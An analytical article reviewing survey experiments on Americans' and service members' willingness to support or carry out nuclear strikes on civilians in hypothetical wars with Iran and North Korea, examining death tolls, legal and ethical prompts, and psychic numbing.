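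Just over 59% approved of the strike whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the difference in approval was statistically insignificant, The Harvard Crimson reports. Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, repeated the comparison in August 2019 with the same news story and found 34.5% approval for the strike killing 100,000 and 33.9% for the one killing two million. Their sample of 444 respondents was large enough to rule out a large effect of the death toll, but not an effect of a few percentage points.

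Slovic and colleagues found far less approval than the 59% recorded in 2015. They recruited volunteers from Prolific, with an average age of 35 and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, whereas YouGov had tried to match the whole adult population. They also say that question wording and events at the time of a survey can change the overall figure. The finding that approval changes little with the death toll has so far held up much better than the finding that about 60% approve.

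### Five civilians for a soldier, or a hundred

The civilians-per-soldier column in the table is the number of civilians killed divided by the number of soldiers saved. Killing 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 soldiers gives a ratio of 5, and killing two million to save the same number gives 100. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he was not surprised that Americans valued their own troops above foreign civilians, but he was disturbed by how far they would take it: "That's a 1-to-100 ratio."

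The ratio can be turned into a test of whether people were weighing lives at all. Suppose that a respondent cares only about deaths and counts one American soldier as equal to $w$ Iranian civilians. If the strike kills $D$ civilians, this person should choose it when

$$20{,}000\,w>D,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>\frac{D}{20{,}000}$$

Choosing the smaller strike then means that $w$ is above 5, and choosing the larger one means that it is above 100. Random assignment to the two versions makes the groups comparable. On this reading, 44.4% of Americans value a soldier at fewer than five Iranian civilians, 47.7% at more than a hundred, and only 7.9% at a number in between.

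It is strange that almost nobody falls between 5 and 100, the range in which a person might favour their own side heavily but still care how many foreigners die. Most respondents probably never settled on a rate. Some would refuse to bomb the city at either death toll, while others wanted to end the war or punish Iran and did not base their decision on the number of dead.

The sum also leaves out the Iranians who would die in the ground war. The version of the news story printed with *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* estimates American deaths in a continued invasion but not Iranian civilian deaths, so readers had to supply their own figure. Someone who remembered Iraq might have expected the battle for Tehran to kill 100,000 civilians anyway. For that person, the smaller strike adds no civilian deaths, and choosing it shows no particular disregard for Iranians. Choosing the larger strike still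 would, because it kills two million, which is 95 additional civilians for every soldier saved.

The version with two million deaths is therefore the stronger evidence that people discount foreign lives. Whether most respondents supported that strike depends on the measure. Sagan and Valentino report that a majority approved of it, but fewer than half preferred it to the invasion.

### Choosing a strike and approving of one

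Slovic and colleagues give the wording of the preference and approval questions. On each question, respondents could choose a slight, moderate or strong answer on either side, but not a neutral one.

At 100,000 deaths, approval of the strike was about 3 percentage points higher than preference for it. At two million deaths, the gap was about 11 points, so at least 11% of that group approved of a strike they would not have chosen themselves. With the higher death toll, some people seem to have shifted from wanting the strike to tolerating it, but hardly anyone seems to have turned against it.

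People could arrive at that position in several ways. Someone who thinks both options are terrible and narrowly prefers the invasion can still think the strike defensible. Others may defer to a president who has seen the intelligence, or feel that a country at war should support its government once the order has been given. The scale also has no neutral option, so people with no strong view have to choose a side, and the 59% includes those who only "slightly approve".

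For the conventional bombing, the two measures seem to go the other way: 67% preferred the attack and about 60%, in Washington Monthly's rounded figure, approved of it. If that is right, at least 7% of the group picked the bombing and then declined to endorse it. They presumably saw it as the lesser of two evils, then said it was wrong when they no longer had the invasion to compare it with. Approval can be higher or lower than preference because it doesn't require choosing between the two options.

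However, the same people usually give both answers. In the 2019 survey by Slovic and colleagues, the correlation between the two answers was 0.81, where 1 would mean that either answer perfectly predicted the other.

### A war that could end without the bomb

The basic story offers only two options, the invasion or the attack on Mashhad. According to UMass Amherst, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who later repeated the survey with questions about the law, objected to this forced choice. Sagan and Valentino had already partly addressed that objection with the version that included a settlement.

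That version was also modelled on events in 1945. After the bombs fell, Truman signalled to Japan that its emperor could stay and would not face trial for war crimes. Hirohito later said that he would have fought on without those assurances. In Preble's description of the Iranian equivalent, Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, would lose his political power but remain a spiritual leader with immunity from prosecution.

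The settlement drew 41.1% of respondents, and about as many, 40.3%, still chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Without the settlement option, 55.6% chose the strike, so offering a settlement reduced support for it by a little over a quarter. Support for the invasion fell by more than half, from 44.4% to 18.6%. Most of those who would send soldiers to Tehran rather than bomb Mashhad apparently wanted neither, and chose a less deadly option when they had one.

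The 40.3% who preferred the strike to the settlement are harder to explain, because the strike would save no more American soldiers than the settlement would. It would kill 100,000 civilians to remove Khamenei from his religious office and end his immunity, so these respondents were not trading five civilian lives for each soldier's. Sagan and Valentino conclude that "something other than pure utilitarian assessments" of American and Iranian lives was at work. Preble calls it a hunger for vengeance.

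Some written comments support his view. One supporter of the strike justified it by saying that Iranians had celebrated the fall of the twin towers, and another wrote "Kill the cockroaches." But distrust could produce the same choice. In the story, Iran has already broken one agreement and started a war, so a respondent might reasonably doubt that its leaders would keep another. Anyone who expected the settlement to collapse would also expect more American deaths later. The survey has no version in which Iran's compliance is certain, so its results can't show how many of the 40.3% were vengeful and how many were only distrustful.

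### Who supported the strike

Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty for murder were significantly more likely to favour using nuclear weapons against Iran. In the 2019 repeat by Slovic and colleagues, Republicans were more than three times as likely as Democrats to approve.

In most polling on war, women are less willing than men to use force, but Sagan and Valentino found them no less willing to support nuclear use, and more willing in some scenarios. The 2024 survey behind *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found the same, with 36% of women and 28% of men preferring the strike that would kill 100,000 people, averaged across the different levels of troop losses.

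Sagan explains the Iran result by arguing that women usually oppose war because they are more protective of those close to them, and that the same instinct leads them to favour the bomb when the choice is between American soldiers and foreign civilians. His account reconciles the result with Pew's 2025 poll on Hiroshima, in which men were far more likely than women to call the bombing justified, because Pew's question did not mention soldiers.

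The answer options probably matter as well. Many women in the Pew poll said they were unsure, an answer the Iran questions did not offer. In every comparison between the sexes in the 2024 survey, whether or not the question specified troop losses, women were more likely than men to say they preferred the strike only slightly. Many of these women might have told Pew they were unsure.

### Blaming the victims

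Sagan and Valentino also asked who was responsible for the civilian deaths. Among supporters of the strike, 84% agreed that Iran's leaders were morally responsible because they had started the war. Almost 70% agreed that the civilians shared the responsibility because they had not overthrown their government.

The first answer has some basis in ordinary moral thinking, which often holds whoever began a war responsible for its harm. The second answer is that the people of Mashhad are not innocent, but noncombatant immunity does not depend on innocence in that sense. It protects civilians because they are not fighting. A man who cheered the attack on the carrier is still a civilian, as is one who failed to rebel against an armed dictatorship, and the dead would also include children.

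It is less clear whether blame leads people to support the strike or the other way round. Respondents who have just endorsed killing 100,000 people have a motive to agree that the victims deserved it. Sagan seems to lean towards the view that support leads to blame. He told Washington Monthly that he was surprised "how easily and somewhat creatively" people assigned responsibility to Iranians for an American attack. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which would inflate both figures somewhat. To test whether blame causes support, an experiment would have to vary how much say the Iranian public had in the war, for example by telling half the respondents that Iranians had protested against it.

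### Opposed in principle

Large majorities of Americans opposed first use in ordinary polls from the same period. In a YouGov/HuffPost poll from the summer of 2016, 50% said that the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and another 17% said it should never use them. In a 2010 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 57% gave the first answer and 20% gave the second.

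Both kinds of result can be accurate only if many people hold both views. If 67% reject first use in general and 59% approve of it in the Iran story, the two groups must overlap by at least

$$67+59-100=26\ \text{percentage points}$$

and the Chicago figures would make the overlap 36 points. The polls questioned different people in different years, so these are rough numbers, but something like a quarter of Americans or more would say that their country should not use nuclear weapons first and then approve when it did. Tannenwald, whose theory the survey was testing, called the findings disturbing. "When you push people in a crisis," she told Washington Monthly, "then they seem quite willing."

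The Iran scenario gives respondents several reasons to support a nuclear strike: Iran attacked first, Americans have already died, and thousands more will die unless the president acts. Preble suggested in 2017 that Iran's attacking first mattered a great deal, and that the public might be much less willing to support a nuclear strike if the United States struck first. Sagan also warned against applying the Iran results to North Korea, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons against South Korea, Japan or the nearly 30,000 American troops in the region.

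### North Korea: a strike with no war under way

Two years later, Sagan, Valentino and Alida Haworth tested such a case in a YouGov survey of 3,000 Americans, reported in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, 2019). President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, then met its leader in Singapore in June 2018 and announced that the nuclear threat was over.

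In the story, North Korea has tested a long-range missile that could reach the continental United States, and the American government is considering how to respond. One option is a preventive strike, an attack meant to remove a danger before it grows. Strictly, a pre-emptive strike is one against an enemy who is about to attack, but headlines such as Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) used the term for this strike too. Depending on the version, the strike was conventional or nuclear, and the expected civilian deaths ranged from 15,000 to more than a million.

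Most respondents did not want their government to attack. The National Interest's *Poll* puts support for a preventive attack at a little over a third. According to a passage of the study quoted in Scoop's *Survey*, 33% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, and 50% approved of it. So news outlets could report from the same survey that either a third or half of Americans supported a nuclear attack, depending on which measure they chose.

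The strike on North Korea would kill less than a sixth as many people as the smaller nuclear strike on Iran, but preference for it was about 23 points lower. Even the strike on Iran that would kill two million people was more popular. The number of civilian deaths therefore does not explain people's reluctance to attack North Korea.

Dislike of the enemy does not explain the difference either. Washington Monthly compares two Pew surveys, in which 76% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Iran in 2015 and 78% had one of North Korea in 2017. More had a *very* unfavourable view of North Korea (61%) than of Iran (48%). If hostility alone explained support, the strike on North Korea should have been more popular than the strike on Iran.

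That leaves several differences between the stories, which the two surveys can't separate:

- North Korea has not killed any Americans, so there is nothing to avenge.
- No American soldiers are dying. The lives that a strike might save belong to a future war that may never happen, so nobody can work out a ratio of civilians to soldiers.
- North Korea has nuclear weapons and might use them in reply.
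- A preventive strike is aimed at weapons, while the attack on Mashhad is aimed at civilians.

The last of these should have made the Korean strike easier to accept, at least for people who take noncombatant immunity seriously. The strike still faces a legal objection, but a different one. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) describes the first survey as asking about a flagrant breach of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war, and the second as asking about a breach of the UN Charter, which restricts when states may resort to force. Americans seem more reluctant to start a war than to kill civilians in one that the other side started. However, fear of North Korea's arsenal could produce the same pattern. An experiment with a nuclear-armed enemy that had attacked first would help to distinguish between these explanations.

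Approval fell much less than preference did. Approval was 59% for either nuclear strike on Iran and 50% for the strike on North Korea, where at least 17% of respondents approved of an attack they would not have chosen. Across the four attacks with both figures, preference ranged from 33% to 67%, while approval ranged only from 50% to about 60%. A president who wanted to strike North Korea would have started with two-thirds of the public preferring another option, but might have had the approval of half the public once the order was given. The approval question did not cover any North Korean retaliation.

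People who favoured attacking North Korea were also largely indifferent to the death toll. Haworth and colleagues write that support among many of these "hawks" did not significantly decrease when the strike was nuclear and would kill a million North Korean civilians. In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, Koch and Wells (2019) called it shocking that a third of the public would support a nuclear strike while talks with North Korea were still possible.

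The surveys are four years apart and differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that nuclear strikes have two kinds of supporters. Perhaps a third of Americans would choose a strike with no war under way, many of them almost regardless of how many foreigners it would kill. Another fifth or so would choose one only in circumstances like those of the Iran story, where the enemy has attacked first and cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, and continuing the war would kill thousands more Americans.

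## Do law and moral principle hold people back?

The news story about Iran told readers that the attack on Mashhad would mean "deliberately killing civilians", but not that this is a war crime. Charli Carpenter, who studies the laws of war at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Alexander Montgomery of Reed College suspected that the omission had affected people's answers. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated a key question from the survey with a new sample and varied what people had to think about before answering it.

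### One war, three ways of asking

Carpenter and Montgomery surveyed 2,500 Americans through YouGov. Every respondent read about the hypothetical stalled invasion of Iran and a strike on a city that would kill 100,000 civilians. They call the strike saturation bombing, meaning the bombing of a whole city rather than particular targets in it. The closest comparison in the 2015 survey is therefore the conventional attack, which 67% preferred.

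The two researchers describe their questions in openGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. One group chose between the strike and the ground war, exactly as in 2015. Some groups first had to say whether attacking civilians in war was legal, and some read that bombing of this kind is always illegal. Others first said how much they agreed that "it is wrong to intentionally and directly attack the civilian population in war". Another group had no list of options and wrote what they would do as president.

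| How people answered | Chose the strike (%) |
|---|---|
| Strike or ground war, with no earlier question on law or ethics | 57 |
| Strike or ground war, after a question on the ethics of attacking civilians | 46 |
| In their own words, as president | 34 |

The ethics question lowered support by 11 points, which would exceed the margin of sampling error even with only 200 people in each group. It only made respondents consider a principle that most of them already accepted, without giving them any facts or arguments. About 80% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that attacking civilians is wrong, while about 10% disagreed and about 10% were unsure.

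About 80% also knew that targeting civilians is illegal. Of those, 45% chose the strike, compared with 72% of those who got the law wrong. This 27-point gap is much wider than 11 points, but it is weaker evidence because knowledge of the law was not randomly assigned. People who knew the law may have been better educated or less hostile to Iran to begin with.

People who choose to bomb a city have a motive to think the choice was lawful, so support for a strike can also influence beliefs about the law. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found that inviting people to express a preference about war crimes worsened their understanding of the law. According to UMass Amherst, people were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal if they had considered the Iran story first.

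Suppose, though, that knowledge of the law does all the work, and that these figures describe the same respondents. Support across the whole group would then be

$$0.80\times 45+0.20\times 72=36+14=50\%$$

Teaching the law to everyone who didn't know it would lower support by only 5 points, to 45%. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that the country needs more education on the Geneva Conventions, but judging by their own data, there is not much ignorance left to correct. About 36% of the group chose the strike knowing that it was illegal, which is seven in ten of those who chose it.

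### The 2020 exchange

Sagan and Valentino responded in the journal *International Security*, and Carpenter and Montgomery answered them there. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restated their results and stood by their conclusion. That conclusion applies "when provoked" and where American soldiers' lives are at stake, two conditions that news reports often omitted.

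They also wrote that they had found the level of public support "deeply troubling" and had proposed research on ways to reduce it. A single ethics question that lowers support by 11 points is presumably the kind of measure they had in mind. So the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about which way of asking comes closer to a real decision.

Carpenter and Montgomery object first to the forced choice between the strike and the ground war. When they let people answer freely, nearly half rejected both. These respondents wanted to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets, and some said they would never have entered the war. Carpenter and Montgomery think the forced choice exaggerated support for the strike by hiding these views.

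The version of the 2015 survey that offered a diplomatic settlement provides a partial answer. About 40% still chose a nuclear attack, compared with 34% who chose the attack in the replication's open question. Two teams using different methods thus found that at least a third of the public, but less than half, wants to bomb the city even when there is another option.

The objection holds against any claim that most Americans *want* to attack Iranian civilians. It is weaker against the claim that most would go along with an attack if a president told them no alternatives were left. Some of the open-ended answers also avoid the problem. It is reasonable to wish the war had never started, for example, but that would not help a president whose army is already stuck on the road to Tehran.

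Carpenter and Montgomery also object that the story never mentioned the law or ethics of attacking civilians. They argue that in a real war, officials, human rights groups and international organisations would all talk about the law. Carpenter's 2019 post on Lawyers, Guns & Money adds generals to the list. In the 2015 story, the Joint Chiefs raised no legal objection to the bombing, which may have reassured some readers that it was permissible.

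This criticism is convincing, since an 11-point effect from one question is hard to dismiss. But it does not establish Carpenter and Montgomery's larger claim that a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in real life. Distinguishing 46% from an even split takes a group of about 600 people, and 2,500 people divided among at least four groups gives an average of 625 at most. The cues in the experiment also all pushed in one direction. A president who had decided to bomb a city would have his own lawyers and generals, and might call the target a military base, as Truman did with Hiroshima. A fairer test would give respondents both the legal objection and the government's answer to it.

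The third objection is that choosing an option differs from thinking it right. A person can pick the strike because the ground war looks worse, and still believe that both are wrong. Sagan and Valentino have the stronger position here because they also asked about approval. Approval of the conventional bombing was only a little lower than preference for it, so most people who chose the attack apparently also approved of it.

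Even so, people may approve of a president's decision out of loyalty as much as moral judgement. Neither team asked in its main questions whether this particular attack would be wrong. If most supporters of the strike said it would be, their commitment to noncombatant immunity would look less shallow than Sagan and Valentino believe, although it still would not have stopped them from supporting the strike.

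In the replication, 12% of the strike's supporters expressed a "bomb them all" attitude in their written comments, and 6% did when the question was open, according to Carpenter's post. The harshest comments from the 2015 survey therefore look unrepresentative. But these figures count only people willing to put such vengeful feelings in writing, so they are probably minimums.

*Breaking Bad?* reports that telling people about earlier survey results can raise their support for war crimes. This should concern anyone who publishes in this field, because a headline saying that most Americans would bomb a city may slightly increase the majority in the next survey.

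### Describing what the weapon does

In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells asked people to imagine the damage from a nuclear strike, whereas Carpenter and Montgomery had asked them to think about a rule. Koch and Wells argue that people support nuclear strikes partly because they have no clear picture of what happens after the leader gives the order. On this view, readers learn very little about burns or radiation from a figure of 100,000 dead.

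Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) describes two survey experiments conducted on representative samples of Americans in 2018, the year the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran. One gave people information about the human and material harm from conventional and nuclear attacks. The other gave them information about how likely the enemy was to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

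Both kinds of information reduced support for a nuclear strike. The Digest gives only the direction of these effects, not percentages, so they cannbe compared with the 11 points from the ethics question. Koch and Wells did not think the effects showed a robust norm. Without the vivid details, "substantial numbers", and sometimes a majority, were willing to attack. They concluded that Americans have a tradition of non-use, and that if a taboo exists, it is "fragile".

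Respondents who read the details of the injuries also felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to hold them responsible for what their government had done. In 2015, most supporters of the nuclear strike had blamed Iranian civilians in this way. If a description of injuries can weaken such blame, at least some of it seems to depend on people not picturing the victims, rather than on a fixed judgement about Iranian politics.

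Reading about the destruction of a foreign city evoked sympathy, but it also led people to consider what a nuclear strike could do to their own city. The effect therefore combines moral concern with self-interest, and at most part of it reflects respect for noncombatant immunity. The second experiment is easier to interpret because a warning about retaliation appeals mainly to fear.

In both of Koch and Wells's experiments, people were more likely to support a nuclear attack when the president had made the decision than when it was their own. This fits the gap between approval and preference in the Iran and North Korea surveys. The Digest suggests that people rally behind the president in a crisis. Vivid information reduced support for the president's decision too.

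### The people who would carry out the order

Carpenter's research group, the Human Security Lab, has asked similar questions of people who have served in the armed forces. Unlike members of the public, some of them might have to take part in a nuclear strike.

The first survey in Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* ran through YouGov from 19 July to 5 August 2024. Its 1,500 respondents were 750 members of the general public and 750 veterans or serving personnel. Everyone was asked the first two questions, but only the 1,203 people who responded a second time were asked the rest. Of these, 632 had military training. That military group was 90% male, and 47% were 65 or older, so it consisted largely of people who had left the military long ago.

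In samples of both the public and people with military training, 83% said that it should never be legally permissible to launch another nuclear strike against an area populated by civilians, according to UMass Amherst. Both groups most often named environmental catastrophe and the indiscriminate effects on civilians as the most important reasons never to use nuclear weapons. People with military training were more likely than the public to mention retaliation against Americans, while the public worried more about starvation, fire and radiation.

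The 83% figure measures what people think the law *should* forbid. Carpenter describes it differently in a later column, quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, where she writes that the share of Americans who consider nuclear use a violation of international law has been steady at 83% since 2017. That is a belief about what the law already forbids, and it covers every use of nuclear weapons, including one against a warship in mid-ocean. A person could accept one statement and reject the other, so it is safest to treat the figure as a measure of opposition in principle to nuclear attacks on populated areas.

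The same survey described a gruelling ground war with Iran and asked the military sample whether they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Carpenter (2025), in *US public opinion could tie Trump’s hands in war with Iran*, reports that about half said they would obey and more than a third said they would refuse. Another 15% chose "other", mostly explaining that they would disobey, demand answers, desert or resign.

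The lab repeated the question with 750 veterans and serving personnel from 9 to 23 June 2025, a period in which Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes the scenario as an order to participate in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse and 14% chose "other". Some in this last group said their decision would depend on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons first or whether they trusted the president's motives, and one expected to become "violently ill".

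The 5-point fall in willingness to obey over a year, which Carpenter finds heartening, may be due to chance. Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points for the military sample, so the margin on the difference between them is about 6 points. In 2025, the gap between those who would comply and those who would refuse was only 2 points, so the sample is best described as evenly divided.

She also suggests that the nuclear taboo may be getting stronger, because support for leaving the decision to the president alone fell by 10 points as the 2025 crisis unfolded. Over the whole survey, 32% favoured that arrangement, 47% would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances" and 21% said never. But the share saying never had also been 21% the year before, and it should have risen if the taboo in Tannenwald's sense had grown stronger. The 10-point fall looks more like distrust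 of a president with sole control during a war.

Among those in the 2025 survey who wanted restrictions on nuclear use, 62% would allow it only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, while 33% would limit it to strictly military targets. These respondents seem to care more about who uses nuclear weapons first than about whether the target is a city.

### A reminder before the order

The lab ran an experiment much like Carpenter and Montgomery's in a separate poll of 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, which Carpenter and a colleague describe in Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and a court can punish them for getting either wrong. Some troops answered questions about that duty before considering specific orders, while others considered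 the orders first.

Among troops who had not first thought about unlawful orders, 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56% of those who had. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 13-point difference is roughly twice its margin of error. In another part of the survey, explicitly reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 points.

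Most of these troops already knew they had a duty to refuse some orders. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". When they described in their own words which orders they would have to refuse, 26% mentioned harming civilians, the most common example. Evidently, many could state the rule in general but did not apply it to a nuclear bomb.

Both figures for active-duty troops are well above the 44% in the other June survey. Serving personnel may be more obedient than veterans, who no longer face a court martial. The questionnaires also differed. The one that produced the 44% was about nuclear weapons and the limits on their use, and if those questions came first, they could themselves have acted as a reminder. Its "other" option also let hesitant people avoid the main answers. No single percentage from these polls shows how many Americans in uniform would carry out such an order.

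### Agreeing with a rule and breaking it

In the replication group that considered the ethics first, about 80% agreed that attacking civilians is wrong and 46% then chose to attack them, so at least 26% (80 + 46 − 100) did both. Similarly, in the 2024 military sample, if 83% think a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal and half would obey an order to launch one, at least a third hold both positions.

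Some people support a strike that conflicts with a principle they sincerely hold because they aren't thinking of that principle while they read about dying soldiers. A question that brings it to mind changes some of their answers. Thinking about ethics reduced support for the strike from 57% to 46%, and thinking about unlawful orders reduced obedience from 69% to 56%. In both cases, a little under a fifth of those who would have gone ahead no longer did.

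The other four-fifths need a different explanation, and part of it may be what people mean by "wrong". Many people who say that lying is wrong would lie to protect a friend, because they think the rule holds unless there is a strong enough reason to break it. Carpenter and Montgomery report that people agreed that attacking civilians is "always wrong", but the survey statement they quote does not contain the word "always". The 80% also includes people who agreed only somewhat. Those who agreed strongly were much less likely to support the bombing, as one would expect if the rule mainly restrains people who think it has no exceptions.

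The legal rule of noncombatant immunity forbids attacks aimed at civilians even when such attacks would save soldiers' lives, and armies seldom have any other reason to consider them. A public that accepts the rule but abandons it when breaking it would save soldiers therefore accepts a considerably weaker rule than the legal one.

Feeling less responsible for a strike also makes people more willing to support it. A citizen who approves of the president's strike has not ordered it, and a service member who obeys may feel that the guilt belongs to whoever gave the order. Consistent with this, Koch and Wells found that people support a president's attack more readily than one they would order themselves. American military law, however, does not accept following orders as a defence.

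Finally, a general question about civilians does not mention American soldiers. openDemocracy's *Use of force* describes most Americans as judging the ethics of war with a heavy bias towards protecting American lives. Someone with that bias can agree that attacking civilians is wrong when no American lives are at stake. In the Iran story, keeping to that principle would mean losing 20,000 soldiers, which a large part of the public is unwilling to accept.

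## Why people approve: saving troops, punishing the enemy and failing to weigh numbers

In the 2015 survey, the strike on Iran always saved 20,000 soldiers, so the results could not show how far support depended on that number. In 2024 Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and four co-authors varied the number in their survey for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They recruited 2,957 American adults through Prolific, with about equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats, and divided them among fourteen versions of the Iran story.

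In ten versions of the scenario, finishing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American troops, and a nuclear strike on Mashhad would prevent all of those deaths. Two more versions gave no figure for troop deaths and instead described political tension and public opposition at home caused by the long war. At each level, one group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and another read that it would kill two million. The percentages in this section are calculated from the counts in the study's supplement.

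| American deaths if the ground war goes on | Prefer the strike killing 100,000 (%) | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Prefer the strike killing 2 million (%) | Civilians killed per soldier saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 | – | 14.8 | – |
| 100 | 20.8 | 1,000 | 22.7 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 100 | 24.7 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 31.9 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 45.9 | 5 | 35.9 | 100 |
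| 40,000 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 35.9 | 50 |

The wish to save troops is one cause of support. The share choosing the smaller strike rose by 29 percentage points as expected troop deaths rose from 100 to 40,000, and little else in the story changed. The two groups in the first row are less comparable with the rest because they answered about five weeks later and their story gave a different reason for wanting the war over. Even so, about one in seven people in those groups chose a nuclear attack on a city, although their story didn't mention soldiers' lives.

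### Numbers that lose their force

With 1,000 soldiers or fewer at stake, whether the strike on Mashhad would kill 100,000 people or two million made no detectable difference to support for the strike. The usual explanation is psychic numbing, in which people's concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths. If, for illustration, concern rose with the square root of the death toll, the larger strike would feel only about four and a half times as bad as the smaller one, despite killing twenty times as many people.

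A curve that flattens like this is part of prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. It follows that saving a fixed number of lives should feel more worthwhile when the total loss is small. On the square-root curve, cutting expected deaths from 8,000 to zero, and cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000, are worth

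$$\sqrt{8{,}000}-\sqrt{0}\approx 89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{20{,}000}-\sqrt{12{,}000}\approx 141-110\approx 32$$

although each saves 8,000 soldiers.

The last two versions of the story tested this prediction by having the strike reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Support was lower than when the strike reduced them from 8,000 to zero. According to the *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* supplement, the probability that this difference is real is 97.5% for the smaller strike and 85% for the larger. In groups of this size, 97.5% corresponds to a gap of roughly 9 points. But people may see a nuclear strike as a failure if 12,000 more Americans die after it. The supplement also notes that reducing a loss to zero has a special appeal, so the result fits the curve but does not show that the curve caused it.

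The figures in the table also fit a flattening curve. Support for the smaller strike rose by about 5 points per thousand additional troop deaths as expected deaths went from 100 to 1,000, by 1.4 points from 1,000 to 8,000, by 0.9 from 8,000 to 20,000, and by 0.2 from 20,000 to 40,000. Each rate has a wide margin of error, but they decline steadily.

Numbing also changes what a choice implies about the value of foreign lives. If people counted deaths one by one, choosing to kill two million Iranians for 20,000 soldiers would mean valuing a soldier at more than 100 civilians. Now suppose that a respondent feels each death toll as its square root and multiplies the American one by a bias $k$. This person chooses a strike that kills $D$ civilians when

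$$k\sqrt{20{,}000}>\sqrt{D},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k>\sqrt{\frac{D}{20{,}000}}$$

The threshold is 2.2 for the smaller strike and 10 for the larger, so a much weaker preference for one's own side would produce the same choice.

If numbing worked equally on both sides, however, only the ratio of civilians killed to soldiers saved would matter. Killing 100,000 civilians to save 1,000 soldiers should then have been as popular as killing two million to save 20,000, since both kill 100 civilians per soldier saved. But the first drew 25.5% support and the second 35.9%, a gap slightly larger than its 9-point margin of error. Multiplying both numbers by twenty seems to have made the strike more attractive, as one would expect if people are more numb to Iranian deaths than to American ones. Slovic and colleagues (2020) described a related idea, security prominence, in which people tend to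 choose national security over foreign lives when the two conflict, however much harm it does to others.

Some respondents did think in ratios. One, quoted in the 2026 article, found the 5:1 ratio of the smaller strike "more acceptable to stomach". The number of civilians killed began to matter to respondents when many soldiers were at risk. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, the smaller strike led by 14 points.

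The general evidence for numbing is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tried to repeat this, asking, for example, whether it is better to save 4,500 people out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry on the 1997 paper, lists the outcome as mixed because three attempts to repeat the first of the original studies found the opposite effect.

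In surveys about hypothetical strikes on Iran in 2015, 2019 and 2024, the number of civilian deaths had only a weak effect on respondents' answers. The failure to replicate a study of lives saved does not undo those results, but it makes numbness to large numbers a less certain explanation for them. A person who is not numb to the deaths will also give the same answer at 100,000 as at two million if they think nuclear attacks on cities are always wrong.

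### The smaller strike beside the larger

Most of these respondents judged a single death toll with nothing to compare it with. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, and they have found that people often judge the same options differently side by side. Most people have no scale for judging 100,000 deaths until they see another number. In an invented example, people rate how terrible a strike would be from 0 to 100. Those who read only about 100,000 deaths give it 90, and those who read only about two million give it 93. A third group reads about both and rates them 60 and 98, so the smaller strike's rating is 30 points lower for the same number of deaths.

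After their first answer, respondents in the 2024 survey learned that the military was considering two targets in the city. Striking one would kill 100,000 people, and striking the other would kill two million. Respondents then chose again and could still choose the ground war.

| Strike in the first question | Chose it then (%) | Later chose the smaller strike (%) | Later chose the larger strike (%) | Later total for a strike (%) |
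|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6 | 28.2 | 4.0 | 32.2 |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6 | 34.9 | 5.1 | 40.0 |

Among people who had first read about two million deaths, support for a nuclear strike rose by 12.4 points. Of these people, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, while only 23 stopped supporting bombing. One of the 169 wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way", and called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

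Some of that increase reflects consistent preferences. A person who would accept the deaths of five civilians per soldier but not a hundred should refuse the larger strike and choose the smaller one when it is offered. In the other group, 31.6% chose the smaller strike when the larger one was not an option, so such people account for about 4 of the 12.4 points. The remaining 8 points apparently come from having considered the larger strike first. Everyone had the same three options on the second question, but the two groups still differed by 8 points, about twice the margin of error.

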